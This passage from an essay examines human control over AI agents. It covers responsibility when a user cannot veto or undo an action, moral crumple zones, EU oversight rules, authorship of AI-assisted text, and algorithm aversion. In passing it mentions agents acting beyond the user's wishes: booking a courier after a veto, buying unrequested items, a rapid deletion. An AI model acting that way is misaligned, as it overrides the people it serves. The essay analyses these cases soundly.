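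Previews could also mislead a user. Suppose the assistant displays "Booking a courier for Tuesday" a second before it makes the booking, and she can't stop it. The message makes her think of the action just before it happens, as the recorded instructions did for Wegner's participants, and might make her feel more in control. These experiments didn't test such a display, but a designer who only asked users how much control they felt could wrongly conclude that it gave them more control.

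People can also make the opposite error and attribute their own actions to someone else. Wegner and colleagues describe people who were helping someone else communicate and believed that the messages came partly from that person. These helpers often lost track of what they had done themselves and credited it to the other person. A user could similarly underestimate how much of an assistant's output came from her own instructions.

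Wegner concludes from such findings that, in general, the experience of conscious will shows that we think we caused an action, not how the action came about. Readers who doubt that this holds for ordinary movements can still accept it as a warning about interfaces. Ratings and time estimates can show whether the surveyor felt in control of the courier booking. To learn whether she could have prevented it, someone has to press the veto button before the deadline and check whether the assistant still books the courier.

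## Is a person responsible for an outcome they could not override?

Suppose someone runs that test, and the assistant books the courier even though the surveyor pressed the veto button in time. If the van comes on the wrong day, few people would blame her for the wasted fare. The reasoning behind that verdict has three steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it.
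2. A person who can neither veto nor reverse an action has no control over its outcome.
3. Therefore, she is not responsible for that outcome.

The conclusion follows only if "control" means the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true.

### Responsibility without alternatives

One common reading of the first premise is the principle of alternative possibilities, which says that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have acted differently. Everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" seem to appeal to this principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) points out.

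In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In his main example, Black wants Jones to do something and watches him make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will force him to decide in favour, perhaps by manipulating Jones's brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place.

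Frankfurt holds Jones responsible because Black's presence had nothing to do with why Jones acted. We excuse people who act under a threat because the threat moved them, not because they lacked an alternative. Someone who had already decided to act, and would have done so without the threat, is still responsible. Frankfurt therefore proposes a narrower excuse, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

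The surveyor would be in a similar position if her email program showed a "cancel" button for ten seconds after she pressed "send", but the button did nothing. Suppose she writes a rude message to a client, sends it, and never thinks of cancelling. The faulty button played no part in what she did, so it does not excuse her. If she had changed her mind and pressed it in time, she would have had a much better excuse.

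Critics reply that Jones did have a slight alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out this "flicker of freedom" objection. Black has to detect some early sign that Jones is about to decide differently, and Jones could have given that sign. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, answers that such a flicker is too slight to explain why Jones is responsible. The dispute matters less for the email, because the surveyor could have tried to cancel it, which is a more substantial alternative than Jones had. Both sides can agree that she is to blame for a message she meant to send.

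Fischer, who developed his account with Mark Ravizza, separates two kinds of control. Suppose a driver steers right and the car turns right, but the steering is faulty without his knowing it, and the car would have turned right even if he had steered left. He has *guidance control*, because he guides the car to the right, but he lacks *regulative control*, the power to make it go another way. Fischer argues that responsibility requires only guidance control. For a person to have it, the process that produces her action must be able to respond to reasons, so that she would generally act differently if she had good reason to. The process must also be her own, which rules out secret manipulation of her brain.

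This distinction shows where the argument about overrides is weak. Someone without a veto or an undo may well lack the power to change the outcome, but Frankfurt's cases suggest that responsibility does not require that power. If it requires guidance instead, the surveyor met that requirement when she sent the email.

### Failing to stop something

People more often want an override to stop something an agent is doing than to cancel something they did themselves, and a missing control is a better excuse in the first case. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997), John sees a child struggling in the sea. He thinks he could easily save the child, but he can't be bothered and walks on. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him before he got there. Fischer judges that John may be responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child.

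Alison McIntyre's example of a forest ranger, which Fischer discusses, shows that responsibility can depend on why a person could not prevent an outcome. The ranger decides not to start a small fire that would block a larger one. In one version, the matches are wet and the fuel has leaked away, so an attempt would have failed, and the ranger seems not to be responsible for the larger fire's spread. In another, the equipment works, but a neurologist is ready to change the ranger's mind if the ranger seriously considers acting. The neurologist never has to step in. McIntyre holds the ranger responsible in this version because an attempt would have succeeded.

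Suppose the surveyor notices her assistant attaching another client's survey to an email and is too lazy to press "stop". If the stop button is broken, she is like John, and we can blame her for not trying to stop the email but not for the disclosure. We can blame her for both if the button works.

A missing override therefore excuses the user less when the agent was carrying out her decision than when it did something she merely failed to prevent. If she told the assistant to send that file to that client, the disclosure was her own doing, and a broken stop button does little to reduce her responsibility. The journalist whose agent bought eggs had decided only to look for them, so at most he failed to prevent a purchase he had no opportunity to stop.

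### Choosing an agent that has no undo

A person who has no control when something happens may have had control earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use the familiar example of a drunk driver. He may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the outcome because they chose to settle it that way.

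Suppose the surveyor's assistant came with a clear warning that it emails clients without asking and that nobody can recall the emails, and she turned it on anyway to save time. If it then sends a client the wrong date, she cannot excuse herself by saying she could not stop it. She accepted that risk, so the second premise of the argument is false in her case.

A user's earlier choice makes her responsible only for the kinds of outcome she could reasonably have expected. She could have expected a wrong date, but probably not an unrequested purchase of office furniture. To be responsible, she must also have had access to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check beforehand whether the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that designers should make such checks feasible. If a company discloses only on page 40 of its terms that there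 is no undo, it bears much of the responsibility.

A person is responsible for an outcome only if the choice was their own. In a well-known case, a captain tells Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that responsibility traces back to the captain, who set up the choice. An employer who requires staff to use an agent that has no undo function is in a similar position, though with far less at stake. Employees can still be blamed for using the agent carelessly, but not for the missing undo.

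### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that with machines that learn, there may be nobody with enough control to be responsible. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. The operating manual marks this boundary by describing to the operator what the machine will do.

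One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars. A technician on Earth steers it by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says nobody is responsible for this accident and society bears the cost. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself and learns from experience which terrain is hard to cross. If it falls into a hole, the technician gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on information it had gathered on Mars.

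One objection is that the people who design and deploy such machines are responsible for what they do. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote about a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted that delay, but might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. Similarly, the company behind the surveyor's assistant cannot know which email will go wrong, but it can know that some will, and it decides whether users get a veto. Wang and colleagues argue that what users can know, see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is deployed as well as on the underlying model.

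This objection is strong when a designer could easily have provided an override but didn't. It does not show that someone is to blame for every bad outcome. A company might test its agent carefully, warn users honestly and provide a veto that works, and the agent might still do harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The law could still make the company pay compensation. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

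### Tracking and tracing

Responsibility can also disappear because each person involved has only part of what it requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address this with an account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. They set two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking.* The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
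- *Tracing.* At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, and also to understand that others may fairly hold them to account for its effects.

A system can produce the right results without tracking the right reasons. One image classifier appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. The surveyor's assistant would have a similar fault if it kept other clients' surveys private only when the file name included the word "confidential".

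The tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Everyone means well, but nobody meets the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap. The same could happen with an office assistant if its developers know how often it misreads dates but the surveyor, who answers to the client, does not.

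On this account, a veto is not enough for meaningful human control. A person whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on is part of the process but has too little information to direct it. A veto is also not always necessary. On the same account, an automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if it drove only in separate lanes.

The account does more to ensure that someone is answerable than to protect the user. A designer can satisfy the tracing condition, so an assistant could be under meaningful human control even if the surveyor has no say over its emails. Someone would have to answer for those emails, but the emails would not carry out her decisions. The conditions also do not guarantee that the system does good, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can satisfy both.

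### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worries that nobody will be properly responsible, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that people will blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and part of the core melted. They were able to override the system, but their decision to do so was based on misleading readings. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission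 wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident, although its report also described problems throughout the plant's organisation.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane stalled. Its angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, and Elish cites the suggestion that this had weakened their skills.

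Elish's third main case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash. But the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

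Elish does not claim that these operators did nothing wrong, and her cases cannot show how often people misplace blame. She describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, as an exception. In the 1980s, it gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. By the time newspapers covered the accidents, months of investigation had identified the manufacturer as responsible. She suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

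A veto can create a moral crumple zone if it gives someone only the appearance of control. Suppose the surveyor's firm makes her approve 200 of the assistant's emails each morning. When one goes wrong, the record will show that she approved it, but not that she had only a few seconds to review each email.

### How observers divide blame

Experiments on blame can show whom people hold responsible, but not whether they are right. *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung, 2020) reports an experiment in which people exchanged messages using an app that suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the other person, even though that person could have ignored every suggestion. This is the reverse of the pattern Elish describes, in which human operators absorb blame for a machine.

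A survey of 420 people on The Experimental Philosophy Blog compared accidents involving self-driving cars and human drivers. 56% did not hold the self-driving car responsible, compared with 42% for the human driver. People were more willing to blame the driver, but many were also willing to blame the car. The comparison does not show how they would have divided responsibility between a car and a person supervising it.

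Edmond Awad and colleagues came closer to that in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes* (2020). In their hypothetical crashes, a person and a machine shared control, and one could override the other. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. This fits Elish's concern, since a person who fails to correct a machine's error can draw attention away from that error.

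None of these three experiments removed the override while keeping the rest of the event the same, so they do not isolate its effect. A better test would describe one harmful email and vary whether the user had a cancel button, whether it worked, and whether she pressed it. If participants blamed her equally whether or not the button worked, they would be judging her by the control she appeared to have.

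### Overrides in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used to assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. Suppose a bank uses such a system when the surveyor applies for a loan. Its provider must design it so that the bank's reviewer can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
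- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

Under Article 26, the bank must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

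Reversing an output does not necessarily undo its effects. The reviewer can turn a refusal into an approval, but if the surveyor has already lost the house she wanted to buy, the approval will not get it back.

Article 14 gives the override to the bank's reviewer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects the surveyor, whom the decision concerns. She has a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects her legally or in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with her explicit consent. Where the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

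Because the rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank might be tempted to add a reviewer who approves everything. To prevent this, European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

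Neither article is likely to give the surveyor a veto over her own assistant. Booking couriers is not a high-risk use, and the bookings are not decisions about her. If she cannot stop the assistant, she will have to rely on its maker's design choices, her contract and general consumer law.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad recommendations and often override good ones. If that is right, requiring a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without making it safe. Agencies can then adopt systems they might otherwise have had to reject, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

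Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. He does not propose removing people from decisions made with the algorithm.

The best reply is that poor oversight is a reason to set stricter requirements for it. Article 14 already covers some causes of failure, including automation bias and misinterpreted output. Even a reviewer who is bad at judging credit risk could notice that the bank has confused the surveyor with someone of the same name, and without a reviewer the surveyor might have nobody to tell. Experiments are needed to show how often people's overrides improve decisions, and the answer may differ between spotting a mistaken identity and predicting who will repay a loan.

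This reply works only if someone checks whether the oversight works. Telling reviewers about automation bias does not ensure that they resist it. The bank could insert applications with known errors and count how many its reviewers correct, which is close to the evidence Green wants. If the reviewers miss most of the errors, the bank should not be able to cite human review as a reason to trust the system.

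### What makes a veto real

A veto gives someone real control only if she has the information, time, authority and competence to use it. Operators at Three Mile Island had authority but not the right information. In the PocketOS case, the deletion took about nine seconds, so even a well-informed user with a working stop button would probably have been too late. The Air France pilots had full authority over the plane, but confusing warnings and little practice at flying it by hand made that authority hard to use. A bank reviewer may know that a refusal is wrong but lack authority in practice if her manager penalises staff who depart from the system's recommendation.

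All four must be available to the same person at the same time. A company cannot make up for a reviewer's ignorance by pointing to an engineer who understood the system but could not stop it.

When the surveyor has ten minutes to veto the courier booking, the notice should therefore show the firm, the date and the price, and should reach her when she can read it. Pressing "block" has to prevent the booking, and she has to know enough about the job to recognise a wrong date. If the notice omitted the date, she has a good excuse for missing the error, and the designer who left it out bears more responsibility.

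## Does editing or rejecting AI output make a person the author of the work?

A surveyor with a working veto can stop an AI-written report from reaching a client, but blocking a text is different from writing one. Suppose three surveyors each ask an AI assistant for a short article about damp in old houses and send the result to a trade journal. Ruth accepts the first draft unchanged. Colin rejects nine drafts, revising his request each time, and keeps the tenth. Meera rewrites half of the first draft she receives.

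A person who edits or rejects AI output could be the author of the resulting work in some senses and not in others. Felt ownership is the feeling that the work is one's own, regardless of the law. Declared authorship depends on whose name appears on it. Legal authorship depends on whether copyright law treats the person as its creator. Accountability means having to answer for the content if, say, an article recommends a sealant that traps moisture and a reader's wall rots.

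### Felt ownership after choosing, editing and rejecting

*Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (Lehmann, Markert and colleagues, 2022) found that people who corrected a text more felt less like its authors, which suggests that correcting a text does not make it feel like one's own. In the study, 18 people wrote birthday emails and holiday stories on their phones in three ways: typing everything themselves, choosing from lists of three phrases suggested by the language model GPT-2, and letting the model add about a word a second while they stopped it to make changes. They rated their authorship of each text from 1 to 5.

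| Method | Median authorship rating | Average keystrokes per text | Of these, backspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing everything | 5 | 325 | 46 |
| Choosing suggested phrases | 4 | 171 | 40 |
| Correcting continuous text | 3 | 341 | 188 |

People typed about half as much when they chose phrases, yet they felt more like authors than when they corrected text that GPT-2 kept generating. One explanation is that choosing a phrase adds something to the text, whereas deleting one only removes something unwanted. But GPT-2 often wrote things that participants did not want to say, and they were least satisfied with the continuously generated texts, so they may have felt less like authors simply because they disliked the writing.

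In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) compared editing AI text with choosing it. Thirty people each produced four postcards from New York for a public website. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, picked one of three AI drafts for another, and received a single AI draft they could not change for the other. They then marked who each text should belong to on a line from "me" to "AI".

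Participants felt more in control when they could edit than when they could only choose or accept. But their ownership ratings did not differ clearly between the three AI methods, and all three were well below the rating for the postcard they had written themselves. With only 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in ownership. Thirty words is also a light edit for a postcard of 100 to 200 words, so the result applies better to someone who polishes a draft than to Meera.

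Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, gave 176 people finer control. Their editor suggested one sentence at a time, only on request, and writers had to accept a sentence before it joined the draft and could edit it afterwards. Participants still rated their sense of ownership about 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale than when they wrote unaided. Some of that gap may come from the tasks, because everyone wrote an email without AI and used AI only for a proposal and a cover letter.

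A second comparison in the same experiment avoids this problem. Half the participants received suggestions adapted to a sample of their own writing. They felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the others, although they used more of the AI's text. This suggests that people can feel ownership of text they did not write if it sounds like their own writing.

### What people say about rejection

Writers give rejection more weight than it has in these experiments. Those interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) insisted on being able to accept, reject or modify suggestions. Participants in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) similarly tied authorship of an image to directing the AI's changes and deciding what stayed in the final version.

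Such comments may mix up control and ownership. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people said they felt in control because they could reject or erase suggestions, but those who accepted too many found their letters less personal. Being able to reject suggestions may protect a writer's control over the process, but her feeling of ownership may depend on what is in the final text. Whether the person or the AI writes first also seems to matter. *PeerPen* (2026) tested a tool for writing mental health support messages. People who wrote first and then revised with the AI described a collaboration, whereas several who edited the AI's text felt like proofreaders.

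Rejecting a draft can still contribute to a work if it changes what the person does next. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. A respondent who had only reviewed the output wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Other respondents found bad drafts useful because disagreeing with them helped them work out what they wanted to say. Colin's nine rejections might have helped him in this way, or he might have kept asking until a draft looked acceptable.

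The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users whom the researchers reached through their own networks. People may also misjudge why they feel as they do. None of these studies ran a fair test, in which everyone would end up with the same final draft, some at the first attempt and others after rejecting nine others.

People can also feel they own work they could not have done alone. Asked whether they could have done the task without AI, 42% of respondents answered "definitely yes" for the task they felt they owned and 63% for the one they did not. Two respondents had long wanted to make illustrated books but could not draw. They supplied the story and vision, and the AI made the pictures.

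### How much a prompt contributes

A person can also shape a text through the prompt, before the AI generates it. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) asked people for stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. Participants either wrote the whole story or wrote a prompt of a required length for GPT-3.5. When prompting, they could generate each story only once and could not edit or reject it, so any difference between the AI conditions came from the prompt. The table gives participants' average sense of ownership on a scale from 1 to 7.

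| What the participant wrote | First experiment (31 people) | Second experiment (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 | – |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | – |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| A prompt of 175–200 words | – | 4.70 |
| A prompt of 200–250 words | – | 4.54 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Longer prompts contained more of the plot, took more thought and produced stories closer to what the participant had written. The feeling of ownership stopped increasing once the prompt was about as long as the story. Even participants whose prompts were longer than the finished story felt less ownership than those who wrote the whole story themselves. Part of the feeling of ownership seems to come from deciding what happens in a story, and much of the rest from choosing the sentences.

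### Whose name goes on the work

Ruth may feel that the article is not hers and sign it anyway. In Draxler and colleagues' first study, participants could enter any author name when they published their postcards. For each AI method, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI, although most thought the text belonged more to the AI than to themselves. The researchers call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

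Editing may have changed how people shared the credit, though the numbers are too small to support more than a guess. Everyone who named AI on an edited postcard also listed a human or an impersonal label. Of the seven who named AI on a postcard they had only received, six listed it alone.

The design of the form may matter more. In a second study, 96 people received a finished postcard and chose its author from a list that included AI, and 71 named the AI. When the researchers attributed a postcard to a human ghostwriter called Sasha, 79 named a human. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit AI less readily than a person, but the test statistic they report is larger than these counts could produce, so the gap of eight people is weak evidence. The evidence is clearer that people's feelings about authorship were only loosely connected to what they declared, with a correlation of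 0.24 for the AI postcards.

Some participants saw no need to credit AI because they considered it a tool, like a word processor. Others thought readers would be offended to learn that AI had been used. Respondents in Wei and colleagues' study also worried that a plain "AI-generated" label would hide the work they had done themselves. Bylines and AI labels are therefore both poor evidence of how much a person contributed to a text.

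### What US copyright law protects

Copyright law takes no account of how attached someone feels to a work. It protects expression, such as the particular words of an article, but not the ideas behind it. Meera's idea of opening with a flooded cellar is free for anyone to use, but her sentences about the cellar are not. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) summarises how this applies to AI: copyright can protect an output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. The report itself treats several kinds of human contribution differently:

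- *Assistance.* Using AI to help with one's own creative work does not cost that work its protection, as Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains.
- *Prompts.* With current technology, prompts alone usually give a person too little control. The Office compares them to instructions for a hired artist, who decides how to carry them out.
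- *A person's own material.* If she gives the system her own drawing or text and it remains recognisable in the output, she is the author of that part.
- *Selection and arrangement.* Copyright can cover a creative arrangement of AI-generated pieces, but not the pieces themselves. In 2023 the Office protected the text and layout of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not its AI-generated images.
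- *Modification.* Changes that are creative enough qualify for protection, which again does not extend to the rest of the output.

The Office doubts that prompts make the user an author because the system decides whatever the request leaves open. The same prompt can produce different results, and a request for an article about damp leaves nearly every word undecided. The Office compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over how the system makes each one. It also does not count picking a single output from many as creative selection.

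A prompt can also contain the user's own expression. In Joshi and Vogel's first experiment, 25 of the 62 longer prompts consisted entirely of plot details and resembled partly finished stories. If the model kept a participant's sentences, she would have a good claim to them, even though she had only written a prompt.

### Thaler and Allen

Two lawsuits against Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, have tested its position, but only one concerns the amount of human control. The other, as Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain* recounts, began with Stephen Thaler's 2019 application to register a picture, which named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author. The Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that copyright requires a human author.

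The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) says the Court could still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case. Thaler's application described a picture made by a machine on its own, so the courts did not have to decide how much prompting, choosing or editing would be enough to make a person the author.

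McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* describes how Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an award at the Colorado State Fair. Allen told the US Copyright Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts and revisions before editing the image in Photoshop. The Office asked him to exclude from his claim the parts that Midjourney had generated. He declined, the Office refused registration, and he sued in 2024.

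In August 2025, Allen asked the court to rule in his favour. The government opposed his request the following January in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), and asked for judgment in its own favour. Law360's case-tracking page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, listed no ruling as of June 2026.

### Is repeated prompting creative control?

Allen compares his use of AI to using a camera. A photographer does not place every leaf in a landscape and may take a hundred pictures to keep one, but she still owns the copyright in it. On this view, someone who rejects hundreds of images and revises his request each time is gradually deciding what the picture will look like. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) similarly argues that when AI can easily generate options, the human contribution to creative work in general may lie more in evaluating,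 rejecting and redirecting them.

Artists disagree about this too. One artist interviewed for *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026) thought that every adjustment, and the decision that a work is finished, helps convey the artist's concept. Another replied that a prompt is a fairly general instruction and that the concept is more than operating the machine.

According to Law360's summary, the government responds that Allen is claiming expression that Midjourney created. The camera comparison is weakest here, because a photographer's choices about where to stand, what to include and when to press the shutter directly fix much of the image, whereas Colin's request for something "more practical and less gloomy" leaves the choice of words to the assistant.

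Allen's argument is stronger if the system follows feedback closely. If Colin identified a particular fault each time he rejected a draft, and the next draft corrected only that fault, the tenth draft would contain many of his decisions. If the assistant started afresh every time, he merely had ten chances to find something he liked. One could use a record of the prompts and drafts to tell these cases apart, but not the number of prompts, whether ten or 624. The Office accepts that its conclusion about prompts may change if future systems give users more control.

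A Chinese court has accepted a version of Allen's argument. In 2023, in *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image of a young woman that the claimant had generated with Stable Diffusion. The court reasoned that his choice of prompts and settings, and his adjustments after seeing earlier results, reflected his own aesthetic judgement. A blogger had used the image without permission, and the court ordered the blogger to apologise and pay 500 yuan. Colin would have a better claim under this reasoning than under the US Copyright Office's, if his revised requests were specific enough to show his own judgement.

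### Who answers for the content?

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose criteria Draxler and colleagues summarise, expects an author to contribute significantly to the research, draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version and take responsibility for the work. In 2023 the committee added that journals should not list chatbots as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity or originality. People who submit AI-assisted material are responsible for it and should disclose how they used AI. Draxler and colleagues report that *Nature* also adopted a policy against listing AI tools as authors.

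Approving the first draft therefore makes Ruth answerable for it, although it gives her no copyright. Under the medical editors' criteria she would probably not qualify as an author, since she neither drafted nor revised the text. Removing her name would not solve the problem, because the article would then have no responsible author.

Readers may also blame a user for a harmful text more readily than they credit her for a good one. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in 2023 that a user who puts little effort or skill into AI-generated text earns less credit if it is good, but can still deserve full blame if it is harmful. In a later experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, they found that people generally gave a user more credit for a good text if the AI had learned from that user's own earlier writing. Training the AI on the user's writing made no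 clear difference to blame for a harmful text, with a partial exception in China. This does not show that users always receive full blame.

However, *What Makes Creation Human?* cites a finding by Formosa and colleagues (2025) that people attribute less authorship and less responsibility to a creator who receives more help, whether from a person or an AI. Responsibility for making something may differ from blame for the harm it does, which could explain why help reduces that responsibility but does not necessarily reduce blame.

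This asymmetry between praise and blame is often fair. Praise for a good article rewards knowledge and work, and Ruth contributed little of either. But she can be blamed for failing to check dangerous advice, unless no surveyor could reasonably have found the error. Doing less work or feeling detached from the text doesn't excuse that failure. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents didn't understand their AI-written code or feel responsible for it, but anyone who relied on that code would still need somebody to answer for its faults.

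The three surveyors' positions differ least on accountability:

| | Ruth accepts the first draft | Colin keeps the tenth | Meera rewrites half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt ownership | Probably low | Uncertain; higher if rejecting drafts helped him work out what to say | Probably the highest, especially if the article sounds like her |
| Declared authorship | She may well sign it, but should disclose the AI's role | The same | She can sign it with more justification, but should still disclose |
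| US copyright | Probably none in the draft | Probably none, unless his own wording survives in it | Her own sentences and any creative arrangement, but not the sentences she left alone |
| Accountability | For the whole article | For the whole article | For the whole article, including the half she left alone |

Meera cannot defend the advice about the sealant by showing that it was in the half the AI wrote. Colin's rejections might even count against him. If the AI's third draft warned readers that the sealant traps moisture, and he rejected it for being gloomy, he saw the right advice and turned it down.

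## Does control make people more willing to use a system and more satisfied with it?

Colin was able to turn down the right advice because he could reject drafts, but he might not have used an assistant at all if its first draft had been final. People may rely on a system more readily if they can correct it, which gives designers a practical reason to offer controls. In the surveys of Microsoft's guidelines, nearly everyone preferred the product that allowed correction, which fits this idea, but participants had only read about the products. Some forecasting experiments are a stricter test, because participants' pay depended on whether they used an algorithm.

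### Adjusting a forecast

People often stop using an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if they make bigger mistakes themselves. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its answers.

In the first experiment, 288 people estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model made estimates from the same facts, and participants knew that these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy, and most had to decide at the start whether to use the model's estimates or only their own. The researchers varied how far those who chose the model could change its estimates. A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested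 smaller changes.

| What participants could change | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Each estimate, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Each estimate, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Each estimate, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any 10 of the 20 estimates, by any amount | 73% | – |

Being able to change the estimates made a large difference, but how much participants could change them made almost none, even though a change of 2 percentiles could do little to correct an average error of 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result, but not necessarily more of it. However, each participant saw only one limit. Those who could change an estimate by 2 percentiles did not know that others could change it by 10, and they might have minded if they had known.

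Participants who could change the estimates also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model, not because their changes improved its estimates. A third experiment, with 818 people, separated the two effects by assigning everyone a method for the first ten estimates. People who had to accept the model's estimates unchanged were more accurate than those who could change them freely, and about as accurate as those who could change them by up to 10 percentiles. But they were less satisfied with their method than the other two groups, which were about equally satisfied.

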